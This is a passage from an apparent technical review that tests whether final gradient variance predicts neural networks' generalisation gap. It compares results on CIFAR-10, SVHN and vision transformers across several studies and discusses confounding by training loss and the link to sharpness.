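Gradient variance does better on the mutual information test, where it beats both the path norm and the sharpness-based bound. Depth seems to explain this. Once the depths of both networks are known, the information in the sharpness-based bound falls from 0.119 to 0.066, while that in gradient variance rises from 0.071 to 0.093. Much of what the bound adds could be learned from depth alone, but differences in depth obscure the information that gradient variance contains about the other hyperparameters.

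The spectral bound, which is based on the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices, has an even higher mutual information score. But a larger bound should mean a larger generalisation gap, and in this study it usually meant a smaller one. The mutual information score is therefore useful only alongside the sign of the correlation.

Gradient variance may predict the generalisation gap partly because of small remaining differences in training loss. When only batch size varies, the final cross-entropy correlates with the gap at 0.440, close to the 0.452 for gradient variance. Training loss cannot be the whole explanation, because when only dropout varies the correlations have opposite signs, −0.402 for cross-entropy and 0.119 for gradient variance. Separating the effects would require comparing gradient variance among networks with almost identical losses, and the published tables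 do not include this comparison.

### Repeated runs

The main results come from a single run of the 2,187 networks. In the appendix, Jiang and colleagues give averages over five runs, and results for SVHN and for CIFAR-10 networks stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1. All the figures below are for gradient variance at the end of training.

| Hyperparameter varied | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | SVHN | CIFAR-10, loss 0.1 |
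|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.366 | 0.045 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Dropout | 0.004 | 0.060 | −0.186 | 0.351 |
| Learning rate | 0.307 | 0.063 | 0.246 | 0.371 |
| Depth | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.273 |
| Optimiser | 0.177 | 0.039 | 0.171 | 0.104 |
| Weight decay | 0.449 | 0.024 | 0.321 | −0.065 |
| Width | 0.162 | 0.036 | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| **Tau, all pairs** | 0.252 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.354 |
| **Psi** | 0.221 | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

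When the experiment is repeated over five runs, tau falls from 0.311 to 0.252 (from 66% to 63% of pairs ranked correctly), and Psi falls from 0.292 to 0.221. The correlation for dropout is close to zero, so the finding that gradient variance correlates with the generalisation gap for every hyperparameter no longer holds. After one epoch, the average tau is −0.025.

The team describe the averages as consistent with the main results and the standard deviations as very small compared with the averages for all measures. That is a fair description of the sharpness measures, the best of which has an average tau of 0.481, against 0.484 in the main results, and a standard deviation of 0.003. But the standard deviation for gradient variance is ten times as large, and the one for dropout is fifteen times dropout's own average.

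The standard deviations also suggest that the published main run was unusual. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by five, none of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, and one can be that far away only if the other four are equal. The main run is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on tau, and on batch size, dropout, learning rate and width. If it is one of the five, the other four must have been close together, with an average tau of about 0.24, an average Psi of about 0.20 and a slightly negative correlation for dropout.

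Chance differences in training are an unlikely cause, because the sharpness measures hardly changed between runs. More plausibly, the team estimated the gradient variance differently in the main run, perhaps from a different number of examples. If that estimate was more precise, 0.311 could be the better figure. But the published numbers don't show whether it was, and the average of five runs is safer to cite.

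### A second dataset and an earlier stop

On SVHN, gradient variance had a tau of 0.059, so it ordered 53% of pairs correctly. Its Psi was 0.131, and its correlation for dropout was clearly negative. The best sharpness measure had a tau of 0.568 and a Psi of 0.517, which is consistent with its results on CIFAR-10. The gradient variance results differ between the two datasets, although Jiang and colleagues consider the SVHN results consistent with those on CIFAR-10.

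Tau fell much further than Psi because of depth. On SVHN, the deeper of two otherwise identical networks had the smaller gap in every comparison, and ranking all the networks by depth alone would give a tau of 0.624. Gradient variance had a correlation of only 0.034 for depth, so it failed to capture the main source of differences between the gaps. It could still rank networks of equal depth to some extent, especially when weight decay, learning rate or batch size varied. The best sharpness measure had a correlation of 0.983 for depth, which must account for much of its high tau.

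Jiang et al. ran the SVHN experiment only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The stopping loss is also uncertain. The main text describes training to a cross-entropy of 0.01. The appendix gives 0.1 as the default for its tables, but its first table repeats the main results at 0.01.

When CIFAR-10 networks were stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the tau of gradient variance rose to 0.354, almost equal to the 0.361 of the best sharpness measure. Its psi was only 0.166, compared with 0.256 for that sharpness measure. The higher tau seems to come largely from depth, for which the correlation rose to 0.273. The correlation for dropout also rose, from near zero to 0.351, while the correlation for weight decay went from the strongest to slightly negative.

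Whether gradient variance works for a given hyperparameter therefore depends on the dataset and on how closely the networks fit their training data. The best sharpness measure had a positive correlation for all seven hyperparameters in each of these experiments, although the correlation for width was only 0.007 at the earlier stop. Gradient variance would be useful for choosing between two values of weight decay for networks trained to a loss of 0.01, but slightly misleading for networks trained to 0.1.

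Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and all convolutional, that they used only two image datasets, and that practitioners vary more than the seven hyperparameters they varied. The lack of data augmentation is another limitation, since most image classifiers in practical use are trained with it.

### Which variance did they measure?

The study defines final gradient variance by the formula

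μ = Var ∇ℓ(w),

where the variance is over the examples in the training set and w is the final parameter vector. This variance is the gradient covariance matrix S, and the formula does not specify how to turn it into the single number needed to rank networks. The trace is the natural choice, and Zhang and colleagues use it explicitly in *Optimization Variance*, for minibatch gradients. But Jiang and colleagues could also have divided the trace by the number of parameters, p.

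The choice matters only for comparisons between networks of different depth or width. Based on the description of the blocks, the networks range from about half a million to about 47 million parameters. Dividing by p would lower the values most for large networks, which also tended to have smaller gaps, so it could raise the correlations for depth and width, and therefore the overall tau. The correlations for these two hyperparameters are hard to interpret without knowing which version the team used.

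It is also unclear whether they used per-example or minibatch gradients. The formula refers to individual examples, but they mention noise in the minibatch gradient when discussing the result. Nakai and colleagues compute their version across minibatches. If Jiang et al. had measured every network at its own training batch size, the networks trained with small batches would have tended to have larger variances. Smaller batches usually gave smaller gaps, so the correlation for batch size would probably have been negative. It was 0.452, which suggests that they used per-example gradients or the same batch size for all networks.

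It is also unclear whether dropout was switched on during the measurement. If it was, a higher dropout probability would have made the gradients noisier while reducing the gap, lowering the correlation for dropout. This could explain why the correlation is near zero on CIFAR-10 and negative on SVHN, but it would not explain the positive correlation at a loss of 0.1.

### Is it a kind of flatness?

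Jiang and colleagues claim that, towards the end of training, gradient variance captures "a particular type of 'flatness'" of the minimum. Their brief supporting argument is that residual connections and batch normalisation have improved deep learning partly by allowing larger learning rates, and that a network which trains stably at a large learning rate must have less noise in its minibatch gradients. This argument links gradient variance to stability, but it is not a measurement of curvature.

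Jiang et al. did not compute the Hessian trace or top eigenvalue, so their study cannot confirm that gradient variance tracks either one. They did compute several sharpness measures for the same networks and could have correlated these with gradient variance, but they published only each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap. Those correlations don't show whether gradient variance tracks sharpness, because two measures can both correlate moderately with the gap and still rank most networks differently.

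The patterns of correlations across hyperparameters allow one indirect comparison. The last measure in the table below compares the Frobenius and spectral norms of each layer's weight matrix. It uses no perturbations or derivatives of the loss.

| Hyperparameter varied | Final gradient variance | Best sharpness measure | Frobenius over spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.452 | 0.570 | 0.563 |
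| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.148 | 0.351 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| Depth | 0.141 | 0.824 | −0.898 |
| Optimiser | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.326 |
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Width | 0.230 | 0.269 | −0.053 |

Apart from depth, gradient variance has the same pattern as the best sharpness measure, with high correlations for batch size, learning rate and weight decay and lower ones for the other hyperparameters. This resemblance is only weak evidence that gradient variance is a noisy stand-in for sharpness among networks of the same depth, because the ratio of norms has much the same pattern when the architecture is fixed. Batch size, learning rate and weight decay had a strong effect on the gap, so any measure that responds to them in the right direction will have high correlations for all three.

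When only depth varied, the sharpness measure ordered 91% of pairs correctly, while gradient variance ordered 57% correctly. This large difference counts against treating gradient variance as a general substitute for sharpness.

Gradient variance could also have predicted the gap for a reason largely unrelated to flatness. At equal cross-entropy, a network whose loss is concentrated in a few examples has a larger gradient variance than one that fits all its examples about equally well, and it may also do worse on new images. Jiang and colleagues did not publish how the loss was distributed over the training examples, so their results cannot distinguish this explanation from flatness.

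## Later tests of the correlation

Jiang and colleagues averaged correlations over thousands of comparisons between networks. Later researchers tested whether these correlations hold in every setting by measuring gradient statistics on other architectures and after other training schedules. The results for gradient variance depend heavily on whether the compared networks have the same training loss.

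### What an average can hide

Suppose a measure is tested on ten equally large groups of network pairs. It ranks 5% of pairs wrongly in nine of the groups and 90% wrongly in the tenth, where only the learning rate varies. Its average error is 13.5%, which corresponds to an excellent Kendall's tau of 0.73, but anyone who used it to choose between two learning rates would pick the worse network nine times out of ten.

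*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite and colleagues, looks for such failures. They argue that the methods of Jiang and colleagues can obscure both failures and successes, and that a good measure should work across a range of environments. Nakai and colleagues use a version of the 2020 paper's method in which an environment is a pair of training configurations that differ in one hyperparameter. The sign-error is the share of pairs of runs, one from each configuration, that the measure puts in the wrong order, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for guessing. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment.

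By this standard, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure was robust. Some did well in most environments. On SVHN alone, for example, a few had low sign-errors in 90% of them. Changing the training set size was enough to make some fail.

Nakai and colleagues write that this study covered optimisation-based measures, the family to which gradient variance belongs, but it may not have tested gradient variance itself. Even so, the results that Jiang and colleagues published show that gradient variance would fail. When only dropout varied on SVHN, its correlation with the gap was −0.186, so it put 59% of pairs in the wrong order. That correlation is an average over environments, so the correlation in the worst environment must be at least as low.

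The maximum is a harsh criterion because one bad environment among hundreds can determine it. It is also sensitive to noise. If two configurations have almost the same generalisation gap, which gap looks larger depends on the test images used, and no measure could predict the order. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore discard environments in which too many of the differences are below the noise level.

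Nakai and colleagues instead weight each pair of runs by how clearly the two gaps differ. For gaps gᵢ and gⱼ measured on n test images, the weight is

max{0, (1 − 2 exp[−n(gᵢ − gⱼ)²/2])² − 0.5}.

With 10,000 test images, a pair counts once its generalisation gaps differ by about two percentage points. However, the printed formula also gives the maximum weight of 0.5 to a pair with identical gaps, because the expression inside the square is then −1. If the code does the same, pairs with nearly identical gaps move the sign-errors towards one half.

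### Gradient statistics after 100 epochs

Nakai and colleagues provide the most detailed later results for the gradient norm and gradient variance. They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10: a three-layer convolutional network (SimpleCNN), a 32-layer residual network (ResNetV2-32), and Network in Network (NiN), the architecture closest to the one in the 2019 study. For the first two, they used 360 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. For NiN, they used 432 because they also varied its depth and width. They repeated the runs with several random seeds and trained every network for 100 epochs, regardless of the loss it reached.

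They computed each measure on the training data and compared it with three gaps, each defined as training accuracy minus accuracy on another set of images. The first gap uses the ordinary test set. The second uses CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test images, and the third uses CIFAR-10-P, which turns each test image into a sequence of slightly perturbed ones. In the main experiments the perturbation was random noise.

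The next table gives the granulated coefficient Psi. The gradient norm is averaged over minibatches, the variance is computed from minibatch gradients at the end of training, and the noise scale is averaged over parameters.

| Network | Statistic | Clean images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Gradient norm | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| | Final gradient variance | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
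| | Gradient noise scale | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Hessian trace | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| ResNetV2-32 | Gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| | Final gradient variance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| | Gradient noise scale | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| | Hessian trace | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| NiN | Gradient norm | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| | Final gradient variance | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| | Gradient noise scale | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
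| | Hessian trace | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Gradient variance was almost useless as a predictor on clean images, where its Psi lay between −0.10 and 0.07. It averaged 0.22 over the five CIFAR-10 runs of Jiang and colleagues, but the two coefficients are calculated slightly differently. Jiang and colleagues gave every hyperparameter equal weight, whereas Nakai and colleagues averaged over all groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter. A hyperparameter with two values, such as dropout, therefore has more influence than one with five, because it forms more groups.

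The correlations for the gradient norm and the gradient variance never differ by more than about 0.03 in the table, as expected if the variance makes up most of the squared minibatch norm at the end of training. The two were therefore interchangeable as predictors in these experiments. The noise scale was not interchangeable with them, since it had little correlation with any gap for the first two networks and a negative correlation for NiN on altered images.

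The difference between architectures is larger when all runs are compared at once, instead of only those that differ in one setting. For the residual network, final gradient variance has a Kendall's tau of 0.35 with the clean gap, so it orders about 67% of pairs correctly. For NiN, tau is −0.31, so it orders about 35% correctly, which is worse than chance.

### Training loss as a confounder

Networks trained for a fixed number of epochs do not all reach a similar training loss, and some end with a much higher loss than others. Jiang and colleagues had stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01. About a quarter of the runs that Nakai and colleagues considered for their later analysis ended above that value, and most of those were also above 0.02.

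The effect is easiest to see when only weight decay varies. The table gives correlations with the clean gap. The perturbation measure uses random changes to the weights, each in proportion to the weight's size, instead of derivatives. Its score is the largest loss increase among several samples.

| Weight decay varied | SimpleCNN | ResNetV2-32 | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradient variance | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
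| Hessian trace | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Training cross-entropy | −0.24 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Loss increase under large perturbations | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

For networks stopped at a loss of 0.01, gradient variance best predicted the generalisation gap when weight decay was varied, with a correlation of 0.449. Here the correlation is negative for all three architectures, as it is for training cross-entropy. Stronger weight decay probably keeps the weights small, which prevents the network from fitting its training images as closely. Training loss and gradient variance then stay higher, while the gap on clean images shrinks.

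When only weight decay varied, larger weights went with a larger generalisation gap on clean images but a smaller one on corrupted images in all three architectures. If gradient variance mainly followed the training loss, their correlations with the gap should change sign together, and they do. In NiN, the correlation goes from −0.20 on clean images to 0.29 on corrupted images for gradient variance, and from −0.34 to 0.16 for training cross-entropy.

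Training loss does not fully explain the correlation between gradient variance and the corrupted gap. In the residual network, cross-entropy has a Psi of −0.03 with that gap, while gradient variance has 0.13. The gap is partly determined by training accuracy, which a gradient statistic can reflect directly. When Nakai and colleagues replaced training accuracy with accuracy on clean test images, so that the gap measured only the accuracy lost to corruption, the Psi of gradient variance fell to −0.03 for the residual network and rose slightly, to 0.39, for NiN.

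The Hessian trace fails in the same way as gradient variance when weight decay varies, even though it measures curvature directly. The correlation for the perturbation measure keeps the expected sign. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that the distance over which one measures sharpness can matter more than the choice between trace and eigenvalue.

### Choosing one network

Nakai and colleagues also tested how good a network a measure would select, which a correlation does not directly show. They used 26 sets of runs, and the runs in each set shared an architecture, a hyperparameter sweep and a type of altered image. From each set they took the run with the lowest value of a measure and calculated its regret, which is 0 if the run had the smallest gap in the set and 1 if it had the largest.

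| Chosen by | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.132 |
| Final gradient variance | 0.160 |
| Hessian trace | 0.170 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 |
| Gradient norm | 0.183 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |

Gradient variance does much better here than expected from its correlations. It clearly beats a random choice, but its 95% interval, 0.111 to 0.216, includes the average of every other measure in the table. With 26 sets, many of which share an architecture or even the same trained networks, the order of the measures is uncertain.

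Unlike the correlations, this test includes only runs with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so no more than about 1.4% of the training images can be misclassified. The gap is then nearly equal to the error on the altered images, and gradient variance can no longer reflect large differences in training loss. The team did not fix the limit in advance. Runs can also have losses far below 0.01, so the test does not compare them at equal loss.

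The test also covers only altered images. Gradient variance might be a reasonable way to choose among well-fitted classifiers that will face noisy inputs, if the search varies the right hyperparameter. For NiN on corrupted images, many measures had sign-errors near or above 0.5 when the learning rate varied, and lower sign-errors when weight decay varied.

### Gradient noise in vision transformers

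None of these networks is a transformer. Zhou and colleagues measured gradient variance in three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and gave a theoretical reason to expect a link between this variance and the generalisation gap.

Their argument uses algorithmic stability. Replace one training example with a fresh one, train again, and measure how much the loss on the removed example rises. Averaged over examples and training sets, this rise equals the expected generalisation gap, because the removed example has become a test example. The gap is therefore small if no single example has much influence on the final network. For losses whose values and gradients change at a limited rate, Zhou and colleagues derive

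|gap| ≤ c_T Σₜ ηₜ √(tr Cov(g_B)),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, Cov(g_B) is the covariance of the minibatch gradient just before that step, and c_T is a constant. The whole training path contributes, not just the final network.

The inequality cannot hold in this form for every batch size. When the batch is the entire training set, the minibatch gradient has no variance, so the right-hand side is zero, but full-batch gradient descent still produces a gap. In the earlier one-parameter example with 100 training examples, the gap approached 0.04, and it does so even if the data take only the values −2 and 2, which keeps the loss and its gradient bounded. For the inequality to hold, its constant would have to grow without bound as the batch approaches the full training set. The variance that causes overfitting, tr(S)/n, comes from drawing the training set from the population, and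 batch sampling is a separate source of noise.

The experiments do not depend on this theorem. Zhou and colleagues trained the transformers DeiT, ConViT and Swin on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, and plotted test error against gradient variance and against sharpness. Test error rose with gradient variance in all three. It was less closely related to sharpness, and low test errors occurred at both high and low sharpness. In residual networks, both quantities rose with test error, but gradient variance followed it more closely.

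This is the clearest case in which gradient variance outperforms sharpness, but it does not concern the generalisation gap. The points for the transformers come from different stages of training, over which test error and the gap often move in opposite directions. A classifier might have a training error of 60% and a test error of 61% after one epoch, then 0% and 30% at the end. Its test error would have roughly halved while its gap grew from 1 to 30 percentage points. A statistic that fell steadily over this run would correlate positively with test error and negatively with the gap.

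Measurements from a single training run also share a trend. Any quantity that declines as the network learns will correlate with test error, including the training loss, which is already computed. To show that gradient variance adds predictive information beyond the training loss, researchers would have to compare different networks at the same training loss, or at least subtract what the loss already predicts.

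### Sharpness across batch sizes and optimisers

If gradient variance is a stand-in for sharpness, how well it predicts the generalisation gap also depends on how well sharpness does. Experiments by Kaur et al. and Andriushchenko et al. had already found only a limited correlation between the top Hessian eigenvalue and generalisation. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, separates the effect of batch size from that of the optimiser, measuring the gap as test minus training cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

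With batch size the results are as the flat-minimum view predicts:

| Network | Batch size | Top eigenvalue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

For the Wide-ResNet, the training losses at the two batch sizes differed by only about 12% on average, so training loss can hardly explain the result. There was no correlation among 20 ResNet-20 runs that differed only in random seed. However, their generalisation gaps varied by only 2.5%, so there was little variation to predict, and a sample of 20 runs would often miss a correlation weaker than 0.6.

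Across optimisers, the correlation in the Wide-ResNets became negative, though not reliably different from zero. Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each component of a running gradient average, caused this change. It reached the flattest solutions, with top eigenvalues of 0.6 to 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for SGD with momentum and Adam. It also had the largest generalisation gaps, at 0.52 to 0.58 compared with 0.18 to 0.32. Without Lion, eight of the nine correlations had the expected sign.

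Lion's networks had test error no higher than Adam's. They fitted the training set more closely, with losses between 0.000006 and 0.00035, compared with 0.003 to 0.004 for Adam. With cross-entropy, a lower training loss alone makes a network look flatter, because curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss. Ranking the solutions by any of the Hessian statistics was nearly the same as ranking them by training loss, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 in absolute value.

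Balsubramani did not measure gradient variance in these networks, but that measure would probably have misplaced Lion even more badly, because squared gradients shrink faster than curvature as the fit improves.

A second problem is that sharpness measures can depend on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling the weights of a finished network without changing its predictions changed one sharpness statistic, based on the determinant of the Hessian, by up to 99 units, while the statistic's range across all 12 networks in that comparison was 241 units. Balsubramani also measured curvature with respect to the network's outputs, which rescaling cannot change, in ResNet-20 networks trained for 50 epochs with three optimisers. The correlation between this curvature and the generalisation gap was 0.49 to 0.60 with batches of 32, but −0.60 to −0.76 with batches of 8,192.

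Those large-batch networks were far from fitting their data, with training losses between 0.62 and 1.28. Output curvature followed the training loss at both batch sizes, but the correlation between training loss and the generalisation gap changed from 0.44 to −0.55. Removing the arbitrary scale of the weights therefore does not remove the confounding by training loss.

Cheng and colleagues found a combination that seems to avoid part of this problem. They paired each sharpness measure with a second quantity and counted how often a network that was lower on both had the larger generalisation gap. For a VGG13 classifier without normalisation layers, this happened 61.0% of the time when they paired the Hessian trace with the length of the weight vector, but only 5.4% of the time when they paired it with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. Across four architectures pooled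 together, the rates were 65.6% and 4.1%.

A plausible reason is that networks with very large outputs are extremely confident and so have little training loss or curvature. Requiring the flatter network to have smaller outputs as well excludes pairs in which one network is flatter only because it is more confident. The same correction might help gradient variance, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. The correction does not always work. For a Wide-ResNet without normalisation layers, every sharpness measure was wrong in 28% to 32% of cases even with the output size included.

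### What this means for a stand-in

A measure that matched the Hessian trace exactly would repeat all of these errors. It would rank the networks trained with Lion as the best, and in Nakai and colleagues' experiments it would reverse the order when weight decay varied. Close agreement between gradient variance and curvature is therefore not evidence that gradient variance predicts the generalisation gap.

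Gradient variance is an imperfect stand-in for sharpness, so it may not correlate with the gap even if sharpness does. If the linear correlations between gradient variance and sharpness and between sharpness and the gap are both 0.7, the correlation between gradient variance and the gap can be anywhere from 0.7² − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02 to 1. If both are 0.9, it must be at least 0.62. Most of the correlations between sharpness and the gap in these studies are well below 0.7, so they barely constrain the correlation between gradient variance and the gap, which has to be measured directly.

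Direct comparisons need a fixed training loss, because all the derivative-based measures change with it. Batch size and the optimiser matter partly because they change how closely a network fits its training data in a given number of epochs.

### Language models

All the tests so far concern image classifiers. Balsubramani also trained a character-level language model, which predicts text one character at a time, and compared its gap with a statistic built from squared gradient norms. For plain SGD, this statistic is

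Σₜ ‖stepₜ‖² / (Σₜ ‖stepₜ‖² + ‖w_end − w_start‖²),

where each step is the learning rate times a minibatch gradient. If 100 steps of equal length all point in the same direction, the value is 1/101. If they are all perpendicular to one another, it is ½. A high value thus means that successive gradients disagreed, or that there were few steps. Other optimisers need a version that takes account of how they rescale the gradient.

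Across ten optimisers, the rank correlation between this statistic and the gap was 0.41 for ResNet-20 and −0.18 for the language model. If each optimiser counts as one observation, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance, so neither value is evidence of a relation. The statistic also mixes gradient noise with changes in the gradient over the whole run, so the result is weak evidence about whether the gradient variance of a trained language model predicts its gap.

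### The studies side by side

In the table, Psi and the other correlations are positive when a larger value of the statistic goes with a larger gap or test error.

| Study | Models | Statistic | Held fixed | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | Final gradient variance | Training loss of about 0.01 | Gap in error | Psi 0.22, average of five runs |
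| Nakai and colleagues | SimpleCNN, ResNetV2-32, NiN | Final gradient variance | 100 epochs | Gap in accuracy, clean images | Psi −0.10 to 0.07 |
| Nakai and colleagues | The same | Final gradient variance | 100 epochs | Gap in accuracy, corrupted images | Psi 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three vision transformers | Gradient variance during training | Not the training loss | Test error | Positive, and closer than for sharpness |
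| Balsubramani | Wide-ResNet-28-4, two batch sizes | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Training loss, to about 12% | Gap in loss | Positive |
| Balsubramani | Wide-ResNets, several optimisers | Hessian statistics | Not the training loss | Gap in loss | Negative because of Lion, but uncertain |
| Balsubramani | Character-level language model, ten optimisers | Ratio based on squared gradient norms | Architecture and data | Gap in loss | −0.18, not distinguishable from zero |
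| Cheng and colleagues | VGG13 without normalisation | Hessian trace with weight length | Low training loss, not equal | Gap in loss | Wrong in 61.0% of cases |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same | Loss increase under large perturbations, with weight length | Low training loss, not equal | Gap in loss | Wrong in 3.0% of cases |
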